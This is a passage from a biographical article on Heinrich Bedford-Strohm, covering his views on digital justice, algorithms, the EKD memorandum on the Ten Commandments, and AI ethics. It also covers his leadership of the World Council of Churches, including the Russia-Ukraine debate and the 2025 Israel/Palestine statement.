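The next day he gave the keynote at an international symposium in Berlin on communication and social justice. In *Digital Justice* (Bedford-Strohm, 2021), he told participants that the option for the poor should determine what Christians notice about the digital world. General talk of a "net generation" or "digital natives" hides the people who are not online.

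He gave examples from several African countries. He cited World Bank figures showing that 1.2 percent of Eritrea's population used the internet, compared with 88.1 percent in Germany. People in Uganda spent on average about 15 percent of their monthly income on one gigabyte of data. In Rwanda, the country with the highest share of women in parliament, 60 percent more men than women had internet access. New networks brought some people online but left others, often the majority, further behind, which the think tank Research ICT Africa calls the "paradox of digital inequality".

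Such gaps also affect whose suffering the world notices. After the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, more than 3.5 million people expressed solidarity on Twitter within 24 hours. Two days later, by Bedford-Strohm's account, the jihadist group Boko Haram massacred 2,000 people in Nigeria, which drew no comparable outcry.

His example of a remedy was a network of Protestant schools founded for the Reformation anniversary of 2017. The organizers hoped for 500 schools and registered 660, with the strongest concentration in central Africa. Of more than 100 participating schools in the Democratic Republic of Congo, only one had its own website. Yet when the network asked its pupils for "theses for the future", those in the Congo sent in the most. The organizers found that online exchange was not enough, so they held three regional conferences in Africa and brought 80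 school heads to Wittenberg.

The pandemic exposed a digital divide in Germany too. Children in poor families competed for the one tablet or laptop at home, if there was one, and some families paid a monthly fee to borrow equipment. Old people who did not know how to communicate online lost contact with their communities.

Equal access to the internet would not by itself guarantee the participation that Bedford-Strohm had made the core of justice in 1993. He cited research, collected by the media ethicist Alexander Filipović, on a "double spiral" in which well-educated people use the internet to improve their education and social position, while those with little education gain much less and fall further behind. He described overcoming the divide as a task but left the means open, with no proposal comparable to the yearly poverty report he had demanded in 1993.

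### Platforms and their algorithms

In Berlin, Bedford-Strohm pointed out that Google had more than 90 percent of the search market and Facebook had almost 2.9 billion monthly users. Drawing on the theologian Peter Dabrock, he explained that a platform with many users can combine their data into products that a new company cannot match, so the largest firm keeps growing. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data, strengthens this advantage because it makes existing data more valuable.

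He saw a second danger in the advertising business. The longer people stay on a site, the more advertisements it can show them. He argued that algorithms therefore promote whatever holds attention, true or not, including extreme content. He thought this commercial logic was replacing the exchange of arguments on which democratic debate, at least in principle, depends.

In Landau he said studies had shown that this mechanism pushed extreme and hateful material to the centre. In Berlin he made the strongest part of his charge conditional, saying that if algorithms really worked like this, YouTube and Facebook were the century's most powerful instruments for turning people into extremists. He named no particular study in either lecture, so the conditional version is safer.

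In Landau he proposed that algorithms should follow the standard of human dignity, that the public should have a say in how companies design them, and that large platforms should give high priority to carefully researched journalism. In Berlin he presented two other models. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier advised people to leave advertising-funded networks for ones that charge a subscription. Ulrich Wilhelm, a former head of the German public broadcaster ARD, had proposed an international platform with public funding and a duty to uphold basic values. Bedford-Strohm was more positive about Wilhelm's idea, which he thought could become a real alternative. Subscriptions would exclude some of the people he had just been talking about, but he did not raise this objection.

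Human dignity is a good standard for ruling out some content, but it cannot be used to rank two respectable news reports, so someone would have to decide which journalism deserved priority. Bedford-Strohm did not propose a body to do this. A public platform would avoid the pressure of advertising, but it would still have to attract users away from Facebook and protect its editors from governments.

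### The memorandum on the Ten Commandments

Five months before these lectures, the EKD had published a much longer treatment of the subject, *Freiheit digital* ("Digital Freedom", 2021). The EKD's commission for social questions drafted the text, and the council adopted it as a memorandum. Bedford-Strohm, who chaired the council at the time, wrote the foreword. He presented the 248-page book at a press conference on 22 April, where he said that social norms had lagged behind a decade of rapid technical change (World Council of Churches, 2021).

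The commission devoted a chapter to each of the Ten Commandments. Because the commandments follow the exodus from Egypt in the Bible, the commission read them as guidance for people whom God has freed, and asked for each one how digital technology widens or narrows human freedom. Its idea of freedom was close to Bedford-Strohm's communicative freedom. It used the Reformed numbering instead of the Lutheran one because this makes the ban on images a separate commandment, which helped it discuss digital pictures. The commission did not claim that the commandments covered everything, and it held that people could also reach its practical conclusions from other starting points.

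#### "You shall not kill"

The chapter on the sixth commandment begins with *Slaughterbots*, a fictional short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. The commission then turned to the Bible, where the commandment originally banned deliberate killing within a community and "an eye for an eye" limited revenge. Later texts extended the protection to foreigners living in the land, and Jesus told his followers to love their enemies. The commission concluded that the Bible tends to interrupt cycles of violence, and connected this with the EKD's doctrine of just peace.

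The commission applied this to cyberattacks, police software that predicts who may commit or suffer a violent crime, and weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Automation speeds up the military "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, and so increases the risk of unintended conflicts. The commission also observed that the demand for "meaningful human control" over every use of a weapon was becoming harder to meet, because no person can process all the data behind such decisions.

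The EKD text also presents the case for autonomous weapons. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge. A robot on guard duty could let an unidentified vehicle come very close, because at worst the robot would be destroyed, while a human guard might shoot in self-defence. Opponents doubt that anyone can program the necessary moral judgement. They also fear a "responsibility gap", in which neither the programmer nor the commander fully answers for what an unpredictable machine does.

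The second objection did not fully convince the commission. A government minister can be responsible for misconduct by subordinates even without knowing of it, because the minister should have found out. But the commission doubted whether such a strict standard would work in the military. This is a better argument than simply appealing to the commandment, because it makes the dispute about a question that lawyers and officers can also discuss.

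#### Its language and its demands

The commission wanted people to stop describing machines in human terms. It argued that sensors register signals but do not perceive, and that algorithms process data without deciding anything for themselves, so it called weapons "autoregulative" instead of "autonomous". Its practical reason was that calling machines autonomous hides the role of the people who program them. Bedford-Strohm used the commission's word in his German foreword, but the English version that the WCC quoted uses "autonomous weapons systems".

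By the same reasoning, the commission accepted that a voice system may give technical information in a call centre, but said that a church or clinic should examine very critically whether to use one in psychological counselling or pastoral care, where people expect a free and conscious response. The commission also thought that AI could only simulate the creativity needed to translate poetry. That claim, made before large language models came into general use, has held up less well than the one about responsibility.

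Its other main demands, which follow the remaining commandments, included time to rest from digital work, fair participation in the digital economy, respect in online relationships and truthfulness on social networks. The chapter on honouring parents called for an economy that uses less carbon and energy, and suggested investing the savings from automation in services such as care. The demands vary a good deal in usefulness. Those about technology at work or in counselling could guide an actual decision, but the short version of the tenth commandment, "Live your dream — be considerate", in Church Times' *Evangelical Church in Germany gives ethical guidance for the digital world* (2021), contains little that anyone would oppose.

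The response seems to have come mainly from church circles. *Freiheit mit Geboten* (Raddatz, 2021) introduced the memorandum to listeners of a church programme on the national radio station Deutschlandfunk that July. Mertin's essay *Dem Walfisch eine Tonne vorwerfen* has a chapter on the memorandum and also covers other modern sets of commandments. An English translation followed in August 2022.

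In Landau, Bedford-Strohm used the memorandum to explain how a society could get out of what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called "anomie", the loss of orientation when new technology has overturned old rules and new ones do not yet exist. He argued from the Sabbath commandment for clear rules on being offline, because constant availability makes people ill, and based his criticism of algorithms on the ban on false witness.

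### Artificial intelligence

AI was a minor theme in the 2021 lectures. In Berlin Bedford-Strohm mentioned people who looked forward to a machine consciousness superior to humans and others who feared a new religion of data, but sided with neither. He was more interested in who was responsible for the technology. He recalled a student from Georgia whose translation app let him read her words in German, which reminded him of the miracle of Pentecost, when people of many languages understood the apostles. The difference, he said, was that human beings had made the algorithms: "Those responsible for this change have a phone number and email account."

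He ended the Landau lecture with his firmest claim about AI, that a robot cannot take responsibility, however human it may come to look, and that this will still be true in a hundred years. He offered no technical evidence for this forecast. It depends on his view that responsibility is part of human freedom, and someone who defines responsibility by what a system can do would not have to accept it. The claim has a more modest use in present policy, where it prevents a company from blaming its software.

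After he became moderator in 2022, the WCC addressed AI several times, though not always in his words. In June 2023 its central committee, which he chairs, issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI. The World Council of Churches' *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023) quotes a passage saying that theological colleges were to consider both good and bad consequences for how humans understand themselves. On 25 February 2026 more than 200 people attended an online WCC panel on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to the World Council of Churches' *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026), the experts discussed the arms race between the United States and China and whether international rules could restrain it.

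Bedford-Strohm made his clearest statements on AI in early summer 2026. In May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI and human dignity. In the World Council of Churches' *What kind of world are we hoping to build?* (2026), issued on 26 May, Bedford-Strohm thanked the pope and hoped the encyclical would have as much influence as Pope Francis's on ecology. He called for effective ways to protect freedom and dignity against data corporations "whose monopoly power is now virtually uncontrollable". He added that the central issue with AI was also the concept of humanity, on which he thought the churches had something important to contribute.

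He developed this on 8 June in an address to the WCC's executive committee (World Council of Churches, 2026). He presented ten theses on AI and wanted people neither simply to condemn it nor to embrace it with enthusiasm. The World Council of Churches' *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that corporations' control of algorithms gave them power over communication and also over the knowledge that drives the economy. This went further than his 2021 complaint, which was mostly about search engines and social networks. He called responsibility "the central characteristic of human handling of AI" and an indispensable part of people's relationship to God. According to e-cirkev.cz's *Moderator’s Address* (2026), he also stressed how much he agreed with Leo, who he believed spoke for all Christians.

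In April 2021 he said that norms lagged behind technology. He made much the same point in June 2026 and asked for a discussion of the rules in "global civil society". This makes it possible for churches in countries with very different governments to agree, but such a discussion cannot by itself compel a data corporation to do anything.

On 15 June, a week after his address, the WCC supported a much more specific demand by signing a joint statement that asked technology companies and states to halt the use of AI in military kill chains (World Council of Churches, *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*, 2026). The demand covers software that generates targets or advises commanders, large language models, and remote biometric surveillance. Bedford-Strohm had listed military use among his six concerns in 2020 but did not mention weapons in either of his 2021 lectures.

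## Moderator of the World Council of Churches central committee since 2022

As moderator, Bedford-Strohm chairs the WCC's governing committee, but he does not run its staff and cannot set its policy alone. He had a similar role at the EKD, which is much smaller. The WCC's member churches represent more than 600 million Christians in over 120 countries, according to Christian Daily International's *'We are stronger together'* (2026).

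### How the WCC works

The World Council of Churches (2023) calls itself a "fellowship of churches" in its constitution. Its members remain independent and send delegates to an assembly, the WCC's highest body, which normally meets every eight years. The assembly elects a central committee of 150 people to make the main decisions until the next assembly (China Christian Daily, *WCC 11th Assembly Elects New Central Committee*, 2022). The committee usually meets every two years, most recently in South Africa in June 2025 (World Council of Churches, 2026). Between meetings, a smaller executive committee supervises the work and answers to the central committee (*WCC elects executive committee*, 2022).

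The general secretary leads the staff in Geneva. Jerry Pillay, a South African Presbyterian minister and former dean of theology at the University of Pretoria, has held the post since January 2023.

The moderator chairs both committees and shares this task with two vice-moderators, Archbishop Vicken Aykazian of the Armenian Apostolic Church and the Jamaican Baptist Merlyn Hyde Riley. He opens their meetings with an address where he can set out his own views. He cannot admit a church himself, because the constitution leaves membership applications to the central committee (World Council of Churches, 2018). The committees seek consensus, so a moderator has to help people from very different countries find words they can all accept. Bedford-Strohm told the central committee in June 2025 that he found it miraculous how often they managed this on difficult questions (World Council of Churches,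 *WCC central committee moderator: we will continue our pilgrimage*, 2025).

The 11th assembly, held in Karlsruhe, elected the present central committee on 6 September 2022, which then chose Bedford-Strohm as moderator. He already knew the organization from his work on bioethics. At the previous assembly, in Busan, South Korea, in 2013, he had led the group that presented a statement on church unity. He remained bishop of Bavaria for his first year as moderator. His term lasts until the next assembly, due in 2030, and he was still in office when he visited Ukraine in July 2026.

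### Ecumenism of the heart

The Karlsruhe assembly used the phrase "ecumenism of the heart" to describe a search for unity that starts from love and close relationships. Bedford-Strohm (2023), in *Ecumenism of the Heart as a Path to Unity*, treats this as the WCC's programme until the next assembly.

His main example is the Lord's Supper. On the 2016 pilgrimage to the Holy Land, the Protestants had to stay seated at Tabgha while their Catholic companions celebrated the eucharist, which he found painful. He favours moving towards a shared meal before churches have settled every doctrinal question, because he thinks their fellowship already obliges them to do so. In his view, Pope Benedict XVI tended to emphasize truth and Pope Francis love, and he quotes Francis's advice to a Protestant congregation in Rome: "Talk to the Lord and go forward."

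The Berlin theologian Christoph Markschies had argued for the opposite order. He wanted ecumenism to put truth first and not treat theological differences as relics of a pre-modern age. Bedford-Strohm agrees that churches should keep searching for truth, but says the search begins, for Christians, with the love they find in Jesus, who never put correct doctrine above relationships.

This requires churches that disagree to regard their own traditions as ways to Christ rather than ends in themselves, admit their failures, and try to see the world as the others see it. Bedford-Strohm also wants more room in the ecumenical movement for free churches, Pentecostals and migrant churches, which have been on its margins. He expects churches to attract people by being credible. He writes that, as a bishop, he never received as many supportive messages as he did after the EKD decided to back sea rescue,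 and that many came from people who had felt distant from the church.

The churches disagree about whether shared communion should come before or after unity. Catholic and Orthodox teaching generally treats it as the sign of a unity that already exists, so anyone who wants to share communion first has already taken a side. Bedford-Strohm was more exact when he addressed the executive committee in Hangzhou, China, in November 2025. According to the World Council of Churches' *WCC central committee moderator reflects on church unity, climate justice* (2025), he said that churches can hold different doctrines of the church if they agree that these need not separate them "in the essential dimensions of our faith". The churches would still have to agree on which dimensions are essential.

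He also calls it "intolerable" when Christians spread hatred against each other or kill each other in war, but he does not explain how the other churches should respond to a member that supports such a war.

### The Russian Orthodox Church and the war in Ukraine

The Russian Orthodox Church, the WCC's largest member, has openly supported the invasion of Ukraine (Ecumenical News, *World churches body delegation makes solidarity visit to Ukraine*, 2026). In the spring of 2022 Rowan Williams, the former archbishop of Canterbury, saw a strong case for expelling it. A church that blesses an attack on other Christians has arguably already left the fellowship, and membership gives its leaders a respectability they can use at home. The case grew stronger in March 2024, when the World Russian People's Council, a body headed by Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, called the war a "holy war". Pillay replied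 that the WCC could not reconcile this with what Kirill had told it in person.

Those who want to keep the Russian church in the WCC argue that expulsion would close one of the few remaining channels between Christians on the two sides and cut off clergy and believers who do not share Kirill's view.

The central committee had chosen this course in June 2022, before Bedford-Strohm became moderator. It condemned Russia's "illegal invasion" but still allowed Russian delegates to attend the Karlsruhe assembly, according to a notice on A Church Near You, the Church of England's parish website. It also invited Ukraine's independent Orthodox Church to attend the committee's meetings as an observer. The assembly repeated the condemnation, called for a ceasefire and negotiations, and rejected "any misuse of religious language and authority to justify armed aggression".

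Bedford-Strohm supported this combination. In his 2023 article he wrote that the assembly's clarity had disproved fears that it would become a platform for Putin's propaganda. He did not call for the Russian church's exclusion. He asked who else could help end the killing if Christians on different sides of the war could not.

He nevertheless sharply criticized how the Russian church defended itself. In its talks with the WCC, he reported, people often justified the reluctance to criticize Putin by saying that a church should give humanitarian help and stay out of politics. He noted that conservatives around the world use the same argument on other issues. He answered with Bonhoeffer's warning that a church must sometimes put a spoke in the wheel as well as bandage the people under it.

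This is a good answer to a church that claims to be neutral, but Kirill has taken Moscow's side. Four years of contact have not visibly changed his position, which counts against the hope behind the dialogue. Expulsion might not have changed it either, but it would have shown Ukrainians where the other churches stood. Christian Daily International's interview with Pillay in June 2026 still covered the Russian church's membership.

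The World Council of Churches' *Report of the Governance and Nominations Committee* (2023), presented to the central committee in June 2023, asked the WCC to "insist" that conflicts be solved by dialogue rather than military force. A general rule against force does not help a country already under attack, as Ukraine was. Bedford-Strohm, who had written on just peace and military force in 2022, accepted force as a last resort to protect people.

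He heard the Ukrainian view directly when he and Pillay visited the country with a WCC delegation from 14 to 17 July 2026. They met Metropolitan Epiphaniy, who heads the independent Orthodox Church of Ukraine and chairs the Ukrainian Council of Churches and Religious Organizations. The council, which was marking its 30th anniversary, represents more than 90 percent of the country's religious organizations. The delegation also spoke with senior officials, including the deputy head of the president's office. Pillay reported fatigue and frustration, but also a strong belief that resistance and victory were necessary. When people praised the visitors for coming in wartime, they replied that they would soon leave, while their hosts lived with the war every day.

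### The 2025 statement on Israel and Palestine

The WCC came into conflict with the EKD, which Bedford-Strohm had led until the year before his election, over Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. The dispute began at the Karlsruhe assembly, where the Anglican Church of Southern Africa wanted the WCC to describe Israel's policies as apartheid. Haugen, a Norwegian professor who has advised his own church on the conflict, writes in *South African, Church of Norway and Church of Sweden pushing for just peace* that 16 churches supported the draft by the opening day. He also writes that the German hosts tried to keep the word out of the plenary session, and that a young Palestinian delegate who refused to avoid it did not get to speak. But the WCC's acting general secretary had also visited church leaders in Palestine and reported that they feared such a decision would endanger their existence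 there.

The assembly's delegates wrote, "We are not of one mind on this matter," and agreed to keep discussing it. In 2024 the executive committee set up a working group, initially with 21 members, including five Palestinians and two German bishops. The group advised that the term was "appropriate and prophetic". The central committee unanimously adopted its statement in Johannesburg on 24 June 2025.

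The committee denounced "the system of apartheid imposed by Israel on the Palestinian people" in the World Council of Churches' *Statement on Palestine and Israel* (2025). It held that Israel's campaign in Gaza had seriously violated the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, and that these violations "may constitute genocide and/or other crimes". It asked states, churches and international institutions to respond to violations of international law with measures "including targeted sanctions, divestment, and arms embargoes". It demanded an end to the occupation and to the blockade of Gaza, and affirmed Palestinians' rights to return and self-determination. The committee distinguished between the Jewish people and the Israeli government and rejected antisemitism. It did not mention Hamas, the attack of 7 October 2023 or the hostages.

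#### The case for the term

The committee's supporters were using "apartheid" as a legal term. The statute of the International Criminal Court defines it as a crime against humanity, so it no longer refers only to South Africa. In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that Israel had violated the article of the convention against racial discrimination that prohibits segregation and apartheid. Pillay cited this opinion as a main reason for the committee's decision. The opinion supports the committee's charge but does not settle it, because the court did not specify whether it had found segregation or apartheid.

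Palestinian Christians called the statement "a turning point" for the churches' witness, according to *World Council of Churches denounces Israel's apartheid and occupation, calls for divestment* (2025) on Mondoweiss, a website that campaigns for the Palestinians. In Germany, the grassroots group Pro Ökumene asked for a fair discussion and argued that the WCC had spoken of a "reality of apartheid" in the Palestinian territories, not of an "apartheid state", as evangelisch.de reported in *Hitzige Debatte über ÖRK-Stellungnahme* (2025). The distinction is useful, but the committee did not limit its charge to those territories and wrote of the Palestinian people as a whole.

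#### The criticism

The EKD distanced itself from the World Council of Churches' statement on 4 July. Its *Stellungnahme zur Erklärung des Ökumenischen Rats der Kirchen (ÖRK)* (2025) argued that the word "apartheid" belongs to South Africa's system of legal racial separation and does not fit the complex situation in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The EKD accepted criticism of the occupation and of Israel's military action, but wanted such criticism to take account of Israel's security and of Hamas's responsibility for the war.

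Christian Staffa, the EKD's commissioner on antisemitism, more bluntly called the charge false, saying that there was no racial segregation in Israel and that many of its doctors and nurses were Palestinians. *Kritik von Christian Staffa* (Cezanne, 2025) also reports his complaint that a central committee had overridden an assembly. That complaint is only partly fair. The assembly had not rejected the term and had asked the churches to continue the debate, but it had also recorded a deep disagreement among the members, which the committee's unanimous vote did not resolve.

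Jewish and Christian-Jewish organizations objected most strongly to what the committee had left out. The Deutscher Koordinierungsrat's *Kritik an der antiisraelischen Erklärung des Ökumenischen Rates der Kirchen* (2025), issued for Germany's societies for Christian-Jewish cooperation, accepted that the WCC had a duty to speak about suffering in Gaza and settler violence. But it objected that the committee presented Israel only as a perpetrator, directed every sanction at Israel and ignored its right to defend itself. The International Jewish Committee for Interreligious Consultations (IJCIC), the WCC's partner in Jewish-Christian dialogue, warned that others could use words such as genocide and apartheid to incite hatred of Jews. IJCIC (2025) wrote that its relationship with the WCC faced "a dire crisis".

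The statement's weakest point is that it does not mention the massacre or the hostages. Mentioning them would not have altered the legal argument about Palestinians, and it would have made the committee's concern for international law harder to dismiss as partisan. The objection to the word "apartheid" is less conclusive, because many critics judged it by comparing Israel with South Africa, while the committee relied on a definition in international law. Haugen, who is sympathetic to the campaign, still expects the term to provoke Israel and strengthen its hardliners. He finds the committee's wording more open than the label "apartheid state", since a government can end a system without the state ceasing to exist.

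#### Bedford-Strohm's response

Bedford-Strohm discussed the dispute in two German articles that year. The first, *Die Israel-Erklärung des ÖRK* (Bedford-Strohm, 2025), appeared in the Protestant magazine *Zeitzeichen* in August. The second, *Mitgefühl oder Empörung?* ("Compassion or Outrage?"; Bedford-Strohm, 2025), dealt with Israel and Palestine as a challenge to the church in Germany.

He also responded in person when Kirsten Fehrs, the new chair of the EKD council, came to Geneva that August. Fehrs repeated that the EKD rejected the term, partly because it threatened the "fragile threads of communication" that still existed. Bedford-Strohm acknowledged the different opinions but said arguing about them must not distract from starvation in Gaza, especially among children, according to EKD's *Especially in times of global crisis, we need international and ecumenical organisations* (2025).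 He said every political step had to aim at ending "the terrible suffering on all sides" and opening the way to peaceful coexistence.

This fits his long-standing priority for the weakest, and it includes the Israeli suffering that the committee had left out. It does not explain why the committee needed a term that would divert so much of the debate from Gaza. He had once said that prophetic criticism requires a relationship of respect, and the WCC had now damaged an important relationship. His supporters could reply that his other criteria, exceptionally high stakes and no time for long discussion, clearly applied in Gaza that summer.

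Bedford-Strohm also drew personal criticism for saying that Jews around the world face antisemitic attacks because of the Israeli government's actions. Staffa called this a reversal of perpetrator and victim, arguing that people attack Jews abroad because they are Jews, not because of anything Benjamin Netanyahu does. Bedford-Strohm may have meant only that attackers use the war as a pretext, but his wording presented Israel's conduct as the cause.

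### Climate and public work in 2026

Climate policy has caused him less trouble within the WCC. In November 2022, soon after his election, the executive committee called on the UN climate conference in Egypt to halt the expansion of fossil fuels and set up a fund for the countries suffering the most damage. It asked the most of the states that had caused the largest share of emissions and had the most money and technology.

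In Hangzhou three years later he promoted the WCC's Ecumenical Decade of Climate Justice Action, which he said would be only as forceful as churches and parishes made it. He argued that politicians who need votes also need churches to explain why a change that brings temporary hardship is a moral duty. He complained that church statements are often too self-referential and wanted churches to talk with politicians about the dilemmas politicians face. This public theology, which he had developed in Bamberg, depends on elections and free debate, so it offers less to Christians in China, where he was speaking.

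In February 2026 he led the WCC's delegation to the Vatican with Pillay and the two vice-moderators, and they met Pope Leo XIV (Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity, 2026). The executive committee had planned to hold its June meeting in Bethlehem but met online instead, which he called an expression of the global tension. His address to the meeting covered his theses on AI and what he called the "unscrupulous misuse of Christian religion" to justify political actions (World Council of Churches, 2026). He meant especially Russia and the United States, according to e-cirkev.cz, and he also spoke about the humanitarian crisis in Palestine.

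In September the Protestant deanery in Passau, in eastern Bavaria, announced that Bedford-Strohm would speak on human rights at St. Matthew's church on 31 October, for the 55th anniversary of the local Amnesty International group. Before the event he criticized the churches for having long dismissed human rights as a secular fashion, the news agency epd reported in *Bedford-Strohm über gelebte Menschenrechte* (2026). He planned to trace the idea of human rights to the belief that every person bears God's image, and to ask what churches can do when politicians invoke these rights mainly against their opponents. The WCC's executive committee had raised the same problem in November 2022, when it warned that "obvious double standards" in applying human rights law were damaging the law's credibility.
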